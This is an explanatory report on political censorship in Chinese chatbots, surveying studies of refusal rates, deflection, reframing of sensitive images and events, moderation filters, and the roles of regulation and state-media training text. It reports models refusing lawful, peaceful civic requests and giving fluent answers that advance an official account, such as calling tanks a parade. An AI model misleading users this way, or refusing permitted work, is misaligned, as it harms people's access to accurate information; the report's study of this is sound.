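*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked DeepSeek's interface from July to September 2025, when it ran the model DeepSeek-V3-0324. About every two weeks, the researchers asked it to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages in English and in machine-translated Chinese. In both languages, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects heavily censored on the Chinese internet. Across all pages, it refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% of the pages on the censored subjects, and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

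These figures count both filter errors and refusals written by the model, and a single passage may have been enough to block a long page. They therefore cannot be compared with the share of short questions that DeepSeek blocked in March.

DeepSeek's decisions hardly changed between rounds. Only seven English pages and three Chinese ones got through on some dates but not on others, compared with 173 pages for GPT-4.1. This fits input filtering, since the filter would have received the same page every time. An output filter would also have had the same text to check, because the expected answer was identical to the page.

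Kimi's filter was less predictable in 2026. It blocked ten identical requests in a row, although Potash had earlier sent the same prompt twice without a block. Filters that check the user's question can evidently give varying results too, perhaps because the company changed the filter between requests or because the filter does not rely only on fixed rules.

### Deleted conversations and suspended accounts

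Yu reported in 2024 that users had to restart the conversation when a keyword filter found a sensitive word in a question or an answer.

Baidu's *ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205*, a technical guide to an older model, describes how filtering works for companies that build on Baidu's interface. Each reply includes a marker showing whether the user's input posed a security risk. If it did, Baidu advises the company to close the conversation and clear its history, and a second marker identifies the message that caused the problem. According to the guide, a filter may also cut an answer short, replace it with a standard reply, or mask parts of it with asterisks.

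Clearing the history removes forbidden passages that could influence later answers, since a chatbot normally processes the earlier messages again with each new one. The user also loses the harmless part of the conversation. Ablove and colleagues found a similar marker in Baidu-Chat's traffic every time the service blocked a question before searching.

Under the safety standard, providers also suspend service or take similar measures when a user's forbidden inputs reach a limit the provider has announced. In CSET's translation, the standard does not require providers to tell users which words or subjects are forbidden.

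It is unclear how often companies suspend users. Ablove and colleagues sent each service about 240 sensitive questions per day of testing and mention usage limits but no suspensions. But they tested from a university in the United States, and a person in China whose account is tied to a phone number and an identity card risks more by testing what leads to a suspension.

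## How often do Chinese models refuse, reframe or misstate?

When Pan and Xu asked political questions in Chinese, four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of them, while five American models refused less than 3%. Other tests have found some form of censorship in about 2% to 87% of answers. Much of that range exists because testers asked different questions and counted different things as censorship.

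### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu drew their 145 questions from three sources. Some concern events censored on Chinese social media, and others come from Human Rights Watch's reports on China between 2015 and 2022. The rest concern Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015. Many of the questions are therefore about protests and dissidents. Pan and Xu classed 30 of the 145 as less sensitive, after checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on them.

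The researchers tested three Chinese models from 2023 (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and four American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). They added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. They asked each model every question once, in random order, in each of 100 separate conversations, for a total of 14,500 replies per model in each language. But they held fewer conversations with Ernie Bot, and only in Chinese.

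A program counted a reply as a refusal if it had no more than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time, but it would miss a long, polite change of subject.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none. The highest refusal rate among the American models was 2.8%, for a version of Llama 2 sold as "uncensored". Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

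Pan and Xu then measured how many replies were "completely inaccurate", meaning that they failed to convey the key parts of a correct answer. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. The rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and about 22% for DeepSeek. The GPT models ranged from 6% to 10%. (Pan and Xu left out Llama, which sometimes answered Chinese questions in English.)

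On this measure BaiChuan does no worse than GPT, but it attempted only about 40% of the questions. If the rate is a share of all replies, roughly one in five of the answers it gave was completely wrong. The GPT models also made mistakes, so only about 12 to 16 percentage points of DeepSeek's 22% rate need a special explanation.

The inaccurate answers followed three patterns:

- **Refutation:** the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China" identifying Wei as one, and added that everyone should obey the law.
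- **Avoidance:** the model leaves out the main point, as in the answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall.
- **Fabrication:** the model invents something, as when it turned the dissident Liu Xiaobo into a Japanese scientist.

Only avoidance and refutation clearly resemble the official line, since a fabrication may be an ordinary error.

The percentages cover single replies obtained through programming interfaces. In manual tests, Pan and Xu also saw Ernie Bot respond to certain questions by suggesting a new subject and erasing the whole conversation, which refusal rates don't measure.

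### Tests of newer models

Most of those models are now three years old. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put the same questions, in Chinese, to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. An AI judge rated the model's answers to 98 of 113 sensitive questions (86.7%) as censored, according to the anoni.net community's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). After Interpretic edited the model's weights, the number fell to four.

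The Qwen and BaiChuan figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that Qwen has become stricter than BaiChuan was. BaiChuan's 60% is the share of all 145 questions that drew a short refusal, while Interpretic left out the milder questions and counted any answer that its judge considered censored. Interpretic did not name the judge or say whether people checked its verdicts. It also published the edited model on 31 October, so a large difference between the two versions was good publicity for it.

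Another company, Hirundo, tested Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct with 500 questions of its own. It rated 46.6% of the answers as censored, biased or propaganda, and 4.0% after modifying the model. Hirundo's business includes correcting open-weight models for organizations. The anoni.net community had found no independent replication of either result by 1 November.

The German company Aleph Alpha published a larger test on 28 September 2026, with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions.

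Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the same questions, and Mistral Small, a French model, to 92%. Claude's result suggests that an answer can fail this test for reasons unrelated to Chinese law. The best Chinese model scored 29 percentage points below Claude and 51 below Mistral, so the apparent size of the problem depends a good deal on the comparison model.

Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies that want to avoid foreign suppliers. Jarvis AI points out that Aleph Alpha therefore gains from making Chinese competitors look unreliable, but that it also published its method and sample answers, so others can check the work.

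Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found more mixed results. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes the test, which was published on 12 October and used hundreds of open questions in five languages. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers had documented the violations extensively. Some models from outside China occasionally repeated Party narratives.

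DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer difficult questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but often endorsed the official position instead. A user who switched from DeepSeek to one of these models would get many more answers, though the answers would not necessarily be more accurate.

Press coverage tends to focus on the most striking failures. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) described Qwen in October as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh", the cartoon bear that Chinese internet users have compared to Xi Jinping. "No memory" describes what users see, but Casademunt and colleagues' tests suggest that Qwen models retain at least some knowledge of Tiananmen.

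### Why the percentages differ so much

The choice of questions has the largest effect. Aleph Alpha picked subjects it expected to cause trouble. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* instead used a plain request, "Tell me about [Person X]", for 2,371 political figures from around the world. The 14 models it tested, in versions from 2024, refused only 3.3% of more than 156,000 requests, made in up to six languages.

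That average covers Western and Russian models as well as Chinese ones, and few of the people were Chinese. DeepSeek V2.5 and Qwen 2.5 refused more often for people born in China than for people from elsewhere. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan showed no such pattern. The study offers little evidence on what models omit about Chinese figures. For example, the models agreed on which alleged crimes an answer should mention for only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

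Some of those refusals were probably harmless, because they include cases where a model reports having no information about a minor politician. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused more than most models, most often for people from the United States and other developed countries. A high refusal rate can therefore reflect a company's caution about politics in general.

The way refusals are scored can even reverse a result. Vals AI rates each answer from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China) and lets readers decide how to treat refusals. A hypothetical model might refuse 60 of 100 questions, criticise the government in 30 answers (−1 each) and take the official side in 10 (+1 each). Its average is −0.5 if refusals are excluded and −0.2 if each counts as 0. If each counts as +1, on the theory that silence serves the government, the average is +0.4. A real model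 that refuses as often as DeepSeek's could also move far up or down the ranking.

Vals AI's definition of "pro-China" includes any answer that describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so an accurate answer about a successful policy could count.

Ozerov also found that results changed, sometimes substantially, when the models had to answer yes or no. Many then reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Running Chinese models in coding-agent software seemed to make them refuse less and repeat official positions less often. A chatbot's score may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another product.

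### The effect of language

Most models that Vals AI tested, both American and Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Their answers were generally less favourable to China when they were told that they were working for a company in the United States, which suggests that they adjust their answers to the apparent audience.

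Fortune (2026) reported a similar effect in American models. Researchers asked the same political questions in both languages and compared each pair of answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of the pairs for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so 88.2% doesn't mean that Claude Opus usually repeats propaganda in Chinese.

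One study found that some Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in February 2026, in English and in the Traditional Chinese script used there. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none in either language, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both.

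Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have trained its model to spread official views to foreigners, but the evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek Chat's results in the two languages differ on four questions, all in the same direction. If language had no effect, four differences would all go the same way about one time in eight. For Kimi and Qwen 2.5 the gap is a single question, and MiniMax M2 did slightly better in English. Ko also reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but in the published scores, five models have the same result on every question in both languages.

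An answer failed automatically if it contained a phrase such as "One China principle" or "province of China", so a neutral explanation that quoted Beijing's position could fail. To pass, an answer also had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored the answers, with a second reviewer for unclear cases. France's Mistral Large 3 passed four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, so failing this test is poor evidence of censorship by itself. A score of zero out of ten is stronger evidence, especially since Qwen3 Max's answers called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China" and its interface returned errors for several questions.

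### Which requests models restrict most

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts argued in 2013 that Chinese censors tolerate much criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people act together. In a September 2026 study, Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots follow the same pattern.

The requests were written in English in the voice of an "ordinary citizen" and covered 18 policy topics, such as pensions, housing prices and press rules. Each topic had 12 versions. The citizen either supported or opposed the policy, and wanted either to organise other people or to research and write something alone. The setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Across settings, only the names of places and the government changed. Every activity was lawful and peaceful.

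Refusals depended most on where the request was set. Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 together refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

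Organising also mattered, as the theory predicts. The table averages over all three settings.

| Request to the four Chinese models | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Research or write alone | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organise other people | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help one person write against it. A simple ban on criticism would produce the opposite order. A general restriction on group activities does not fully explain the result either, because organising raised refusals by only eight percentage points when the event was something like a charity book drive.

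But the theory also predicts that solitary criticism will mostly get through, and the models refused 41.7% of it. For China, the overall refusal rate was 86.1%, so the models must have refused even the kind of request they treated most leniently at least 44% of the time.

The models could tell the two kinds of request apart. When the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism as not involving organisation 95.2% of the time. The models could still be refusing it because cautious companies block too much, or because of safety training on related subjects.

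American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none about foreign democracies. They refused 15.0% of the requests to organise people and 0.5% of other requests. Their developers may be cautious about political activity in China partly out of concern for users' safety, though the experiment did not test this.

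A broader comparison in the same study was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues asked models to help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election, and with non-political crimes of similar severity. The Chinese models refused more often than the others, and this gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

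Evidence from early 2025 points to similar subjects. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from censored articles. Suppression was most common for the legal system, politics and history, and absent for technology, environmental issues and rural issues. It was more common for specific events than for general themes. Many of the suppressed topics involved criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action. However, the groups were small, with 19 topics on history and 15 on the environment, so a few answers could change the ranking.

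### What a refusal rate misses

Refusal rates also depend heavily on how a study defines a refusal. In Qiu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's interface returned an error or an empty reply for 12 of the 646 topics, or 1.9%. Pan and Xu measured a rate of 36% for DeepSeek in the same year, but they counted written apologies, whereas Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and empty replies.

The researchers looked for other forms of suppression by comparing R1's reasoning, which the interface displays separately, with its final answer. For 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. A written apology or an abrupt change of subject would be counted in this group. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the September 11 attacks and global warming, produced such an answer.

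These 72 cases show that R1 could reason about a subject and then leave it out of its answer, whereas the downloadable R1 in Naseh and colleagues' tests skipped its reasoning when it censored. Counting keywords is a crude method because it would count an honest answer that paraphrased the topic as suppressed, and would pass an answer that named the topic and then repeated the official account.

Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have produced. R1's actual answers used words such as "government", "law" and "oversight" less often than V3's. This is weaker evidence, since two models will word an answer differently anyway and V3 has political training of its own.

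Chinese models refuse less often and deflect more often in Chinese than in English. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their political answers, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies shrank from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that the models were far less restrictive in Chinese, and would miss that many of them were deflecting instead.

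Misleading answers are hardest to detect when they are fluent and on topic. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in nine open-weight models that read images, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models 200 politically sensitive pictures and asked for descriptions in Chinese and English. Some answers called a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing a "military parade", or a detention facility a vocational training centre.

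Across all 21,708 trials, 10.9% of the answers advanced the official account and 4.1% were refusals. The Chinese models advanced it in 18.7% of their answers in Chinese and 7.1% of those in English, although they refused slightly less often in Chinese. When the researchers named a person or event in text without showing an image, the models reframed 36.5% of the time and refused 25.0% of the time. When the researchers showed a picture of the same subjects, the models reframed 9.8% of the time, possibly because they often failed to recognise the subject.

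Yang and colleagues checked how well simple software catches these answers. A search for refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed answers. Adding two more automatic checks still left 83.5% of the reframed answers undetected. In the Qwen models they tested, reframing rose from one generation to the next while refusals fell overall, much as in Frank's comparison of text models.

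Direct measurements of reframing are uncertain too. Three human experts agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals but much less on which ones advanced the official account. Claude Opus 4.7, the main judge, identified fewer than half of the answers that most of the experts considered reframed, so the true rates are probably higher than the published ones. The size of the gap between Chinese and other models is less certain. With Claude as judge, Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as the two non-Chinese models, compared with 1.6 times as often when GPT-5.5 or the human majority was the judge.

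Yang and colleagues also checked whether each answer contained the facts a full description needed, and 84.7% of the answers failed. This figure is hard to use as a measure of censorship, because most of the failures were harmless omissions by small models that had been asked only to describe a picture.

The main measures appear together below. The percentages count different things and do not form a ranking.

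| Test | Models and date | Language | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Four Chinese models, 2023 and 2025 | Chinese | Short refusals | 10% to 60% |
| Pan and Xu | The same four | Chinese | Completely inaccurate answers | About 8% to 22% |
| *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* | 14 models from several countries, 2024 versions | Six languages | Refusals to describe a political figure | 3.3% overall |
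| Qiu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, February to March 2025 | Chinese | Errors and empty replies | 1.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | The same model | Chinese | Answers that dropped every keyword | 11.1% |
| Ko | Six Chinese models, February 2026 | Traditional Chinese and English | Answers that accepted Taiwan's sovereignty | 0 to 6 of 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven Chinese image-reading models, study from August 2026 | Chinese | Answers that advanced the official account | 18.7% |
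| Liu and colleagues | Four Chinese models, study from September 2026 | English | Refusals to help with political activity in China | 86.1% |
| Aleph Alpha, in Jarvis AI | Six Chinese models, published September 2026 | | Balanced answers | 17% to 41% |
| Ozerov | Chinese and other models, published October 2026 | Five languages | Lean from −1 to +1 | Wide variation |
| Interpretic AI, in the anoni.net community's report | Qwen3.8-27B, October 2026 | Chinese | Answers an AI judge called censored | 86.7% |

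## Do the rules cause these answers, or do the training data?

Measurements of refusal and reframing show how Chinese models answer, but not why. The obvious explanation is that companies make their models comply with the law, since officials test the models before launch. But a model could also learn the official line from Chinese text in its training data, without the company intending it. If the training data is the cause, repealing the Interim Measures would do little to change the answers.

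### Five explanations

Under the compliance explanation, companies deliberately restrict their models to satisfy regulators. Pan and Xu also consider several alternatives.

One possible explanation is that censors' decades of deletions had already left little text on the Chinese internet about some subjects, such as protests. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites research by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts on two encyclopedias that developers commonly use as training text. Baidu Baike operates under heavy state censorship, while China blocks the Chinese-language Wikipedia but does not censor its content.

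Deletion leaves gaps in what a model knows, but the training text also contains a great deal of state media, from which the model learns official wording.

Market demand could also affect the answers, since Chinese customers may want different things from a chatbot. Finally, Chinese developers may have had less computing power, money or expertise, and so built models that fail more often.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
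|---|---|
| Compliance | Restrictions on subjects that are sensitive in China, in any language the company trains for, and more of them after new rules |
| Censored text | Ignorance and invented answers about censored subjects, mostly in Chinese, in any model trained on that text |
| State media | Favourable answers rather than refusals, mostly in Chinese, in American models as well |
| Market demand | Differences wherever Chinese customers' preferences differ, including on harmless subjects |
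| Weaker technology | More failures on every subject, and fewer as models improve |

Outsiders find it hard to separate the effects of the rules from those of the training data because the two tend to occur together. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) points out that a developer's home region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its moderation policy.

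### Pan and Xu's three comparisons

Pan and Xu first compared how often models refused in Chinese and in English. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese. They did, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so the language of the training text cannot be the whole explanation.

Training data may still be part of the cause. What a model learns from Chinese text can affect its English answers, and Chinese developers may also choose different English text than other developers do. Following the rules could also produce a gap between Chinese and English answers if a company writes most of its safety examples in Chinese.

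The second comparison was between all 145 questions and the 30 less sensitive ones. Weak technology, general caution or different commercial goals should affect both sets about equally. But the Chinese models refused the 30 less sensitive questions much less often, and their answers to these were about as long as those of American models. The comparison understates the difference between more and less sensitive questions, because the 145 include the 30.

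This is good evidence that weak technology is not the main cause. DeepSeek's results also support this. Pan and Xu describe R1 as a match for the best American models, yet DeepSeek refused more often than two of the three older Chinese models.

The comparison is less useful for ruling out censored training text as the cause. Baidu's search results had confirmed that Chinese text about the 30 milder subjects was available, but the other 115 questions include some about protests and dissidents that censors have tried to erase. Either missing text or compliance with the rules would therefore lead to more refusals on those questions. Pan and Xu also counted "I do not know" as a refusal, so their count could include honest admissions of ignorance. But ignorance probably explains only a small share of the refusals, because other researchers have recovered censored facts from DeepSeek and Qwen models.

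A narrower version of the market demand explanation also remains possible. A company might keep its chatbot away from politics because it thinks customers want help with homework and office work, and this too would mainly affect its answers to the sensitive questions.

Third, Pan and Xu compared models by release date. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused 10% of the questions in Chinese, while the three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. American models changed little over the same period, so a worldwide trend towards caution is an unlikely explanation.

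But only one Chinese model in the study, ChatGLM, predates the Interim Measures. If release dates had no effect on refusals, the oldest of four models would still have a one in four chance of having the lowest rate. Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness. ChatGLM was also already subject to rules when it was released, because the deep synthesis provisions had covered chatbots since January 2023. Comparing ChatGLM with its own later versions would have been more informative.

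Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. They conclude that other explanations may account for part of the difference between Chinese and American models but cannot account for all of it.

Liu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving each model requests that differed only in the country where they were set. Weak technology cannot explain why a model will plan a petition set in Canada but not one set in China. But they acknowledge that the experiment cannot show why the models became sensitive to China, or whether regulation was the cause.

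### How much state media is in the training text

The most detailed evidence that training data cause these answers comes from six studies reported in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers began with two collections of Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

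The researchers searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages. They compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2. This measure is 0 when documents share no sequences and 1 when they use the same sequences in the same proportions. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

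More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Other sites had reproduced the text, so a developer who excluded those government and news sites would still keep most of the copies.

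The study also reports that state material is 41 times as common in CulturaX as documents from the Chinese Wikipedia's web address. That figure probably overstates the difference, because other sites copy Wikipedia too. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state articles, the ratio fell to 12.

State media can make up a larger share of web data in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that it accounts for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. The dataset covers many governments, so some of that material may come from outside China.

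CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave five of their models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. In January 2025 the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state media phrases were also harder to guess because their first halves had more possible endings. The models had therefore probably seen them in training.

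### What happened when researchers added more

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 13b on additional Chinese documents in 2024. They chose this model because it had seen very little Chinese text. They made three versions:

- one trained on news articles that the government had scripted
- one trained on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched by topic, year and length
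- one trained on ordinary Chinese web pages, without any that resembled the state articles

The researchers trained each version on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then trained all the copies on the same set of mostly English instructions so that the copies could answer questions. They asked the copies 144 questions about China in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's.

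After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the changes were large. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said no and described China as a democracy.

Scripted articles made answers more favourable than state newspapers did, and state newspapers had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages. The effect of the ordinary web pages is harder to interpret, because Chinese writers may simply be more favourable to their own country, or the pages may reflect censorship and official language that the search for copied text missed.

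The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. It also spread to Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. The researchers replicated the result with Llama 3.1. The effect shrank when they used Chinese instead of English instructions in the final stage of training, so later training can offset some of what a model absorbs from state media.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that commercial models are trained on state media mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas this small model's extra training used almost nothing but state media. The researchers replied that state material makes up a large share of Chinese text on political subjects, and that nobody can run a fully realistic test without access to the companies. They also acknowledged that the last text a model is trained on tends to influence it most, and that the extra Chinese text came near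 the end of training. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but the size of the shift may be quite different in a commercial model.

### Why American models favour Beijing in Chinese

When a question is in Chinese, a model draws more on what it learned from Chinese text, where state media is common and criticism of the government is scarce. The same model can therefore describe the Communist Party more favourably in Chinese than in English, even if its developer did not intend this.

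Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages in November 2023. They translated each pair of answers into one language so that the nine human judges could not tell which was which. On questions about China, the judges chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Tests with AI judges in spring 2024 showed the same pattern in GPT-4o and two Claude models. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Party.

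The answers could have causes other than state media. Chinese writing could be patriotic without any government involvement, or a model might guess that the user is in China and adjust its answer. To address the first possibility, the researchers looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries with a less free press, models favoured the government more in the local language than in English. In those with the freest press, there was little difference between the languages, or models favoured the government slightly more in English. If patriotism alone were the cause, the pattern should not depend on press freedom. But this is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways.

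The models in the original studies are now old. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, reports that their findings held when they repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5. They have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence the models.

American models can also refuse to criticise Chinese leaders, but the reason seems to be different. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models, nearly all American, for material criticising political leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of requests about five freer countries.

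Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five about Xi, and one reply included a warning that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material. A model can evidently treat China as a special case even when Chinese law does not bind its developer, which is a reason not to attribute every refusal by a Chinese model to the Interim Measures.

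### Why compliance is still a likely cause

Chinese AI rules probably don't explain GPT-4o's favourable answers in Chinese. OpenAI did not accept users from China, and China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so the company had no regulatory filing in China to protect. Training text is the more likely cause, and Chinese developers presumably use much of the same text.

But training data does not explain the refusals nearly as well. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's Chinese-language questions. If Chinese web text alone caused refusals like DeepSeek's, GPT-4o should have refused some too.

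Models from different developers also differ in how favourable their answers are to China. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. The two companies may have trained on very different amounts of Chinese text, which could explain some of the difference. But R1's lean in English is more consistent than the language effect in American models would suggest.

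There is also direct evidence of official pressure. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, on audits in which CAC teams focused on how models answered politically sensitive questions. In the CAC's 2025 campaign, companies changed their data sources and improved their blocking. This shows that regulators ask for changes and companies make them, but it doesn't show how much of any one model's behaviour those changes explain.

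Compliance with the rules probably causes most of the refusals, while compliance and training text probably both contribute to reframing. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. The two causes overlap, because the safety standard requires companies to filter their training data. A gap in a Chinese model's knowledge could therefore come from a censor who deleted a web page years ago or from a company that removed a surviving copy to meet the standard.

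### Evidence that could separate the causes

Internal company records would be the most direct evidence. Labelling instructions, scoring rules and sample answers would show what a company trained its model to do, and letters from provincial offices during filing would show which answers officials objected to. If a company had rewarded the official account of June 1989 after such an objection, the rules would clearly be the cause. The records would be less useful for explaining reframing that the model picked up from its training text, since nobody would have written an instruction for it.

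Researchers could also compare versions of one model before and after filing. Suppose a model reframed 20% of sensitive questions when the company applied and 45% when the company received its filing number, while its answers about other countries stayed the same. The pre-training text could not explain the increase if the company had only fine-tuned the model in between. This test might still underestimate the effect of the rules, because companies know what officials want and probably restrict their models before applying.

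Researchers could also compare two versions of a model that a company has tuned for different markets. If both started from the same pre-trained model and only the Chinese version gave the official account, fine-tuning would have to be the reason. But the company might have tuned the Chinese version to suit its customers rather than to comply with the law.

A version of the chatbot for internal use by Chinese companies could help separate those two motives, because the Interim Measures exempt tools not open to the public. Its users would also be Chinese, and it could use the same pre-trained model. If it answered political questions much more freely than the public chatbot, neither the training text nor national tastes would explain the difference well. The comparison would have to allow for differences between office workers and the general public, and for the possibility that a cautious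 developer applies the public rules to everything it sells.

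## What can people in China learn from chatbots?

Most people in mainland China who use a chatbot use one that has completed filing. The China Internet Network Information Center, the state body that publishes internet statistics, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. The number has very likely grown since. DeepSeek alone claims more than 600 million users, according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. That figure probably includes people abroad or counts some people more than once.

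### The alternatives to a filed service

Both the Chinese government and American AI companies restrict access to foreign chatbots in China. China blocks ChatGPT, so users there need a VPN, software that sends their traffic through another country. Neither Anthropic's Claude nor OpenAI's GPT series officially supports users in mainland China (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). Anthropic stepped up its efforts to detect indirect access after reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

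One concern behind the American restrictions is that Chinese developers copy American models by training on their answers. Qian, in *How to buy cheap Claude tokens*, cites a White House memo of April 2026 that accused Chinese entities of doing this through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The restrictions have little to do with what Chinese people may read, but they also block other users, such as a student with a question about history.

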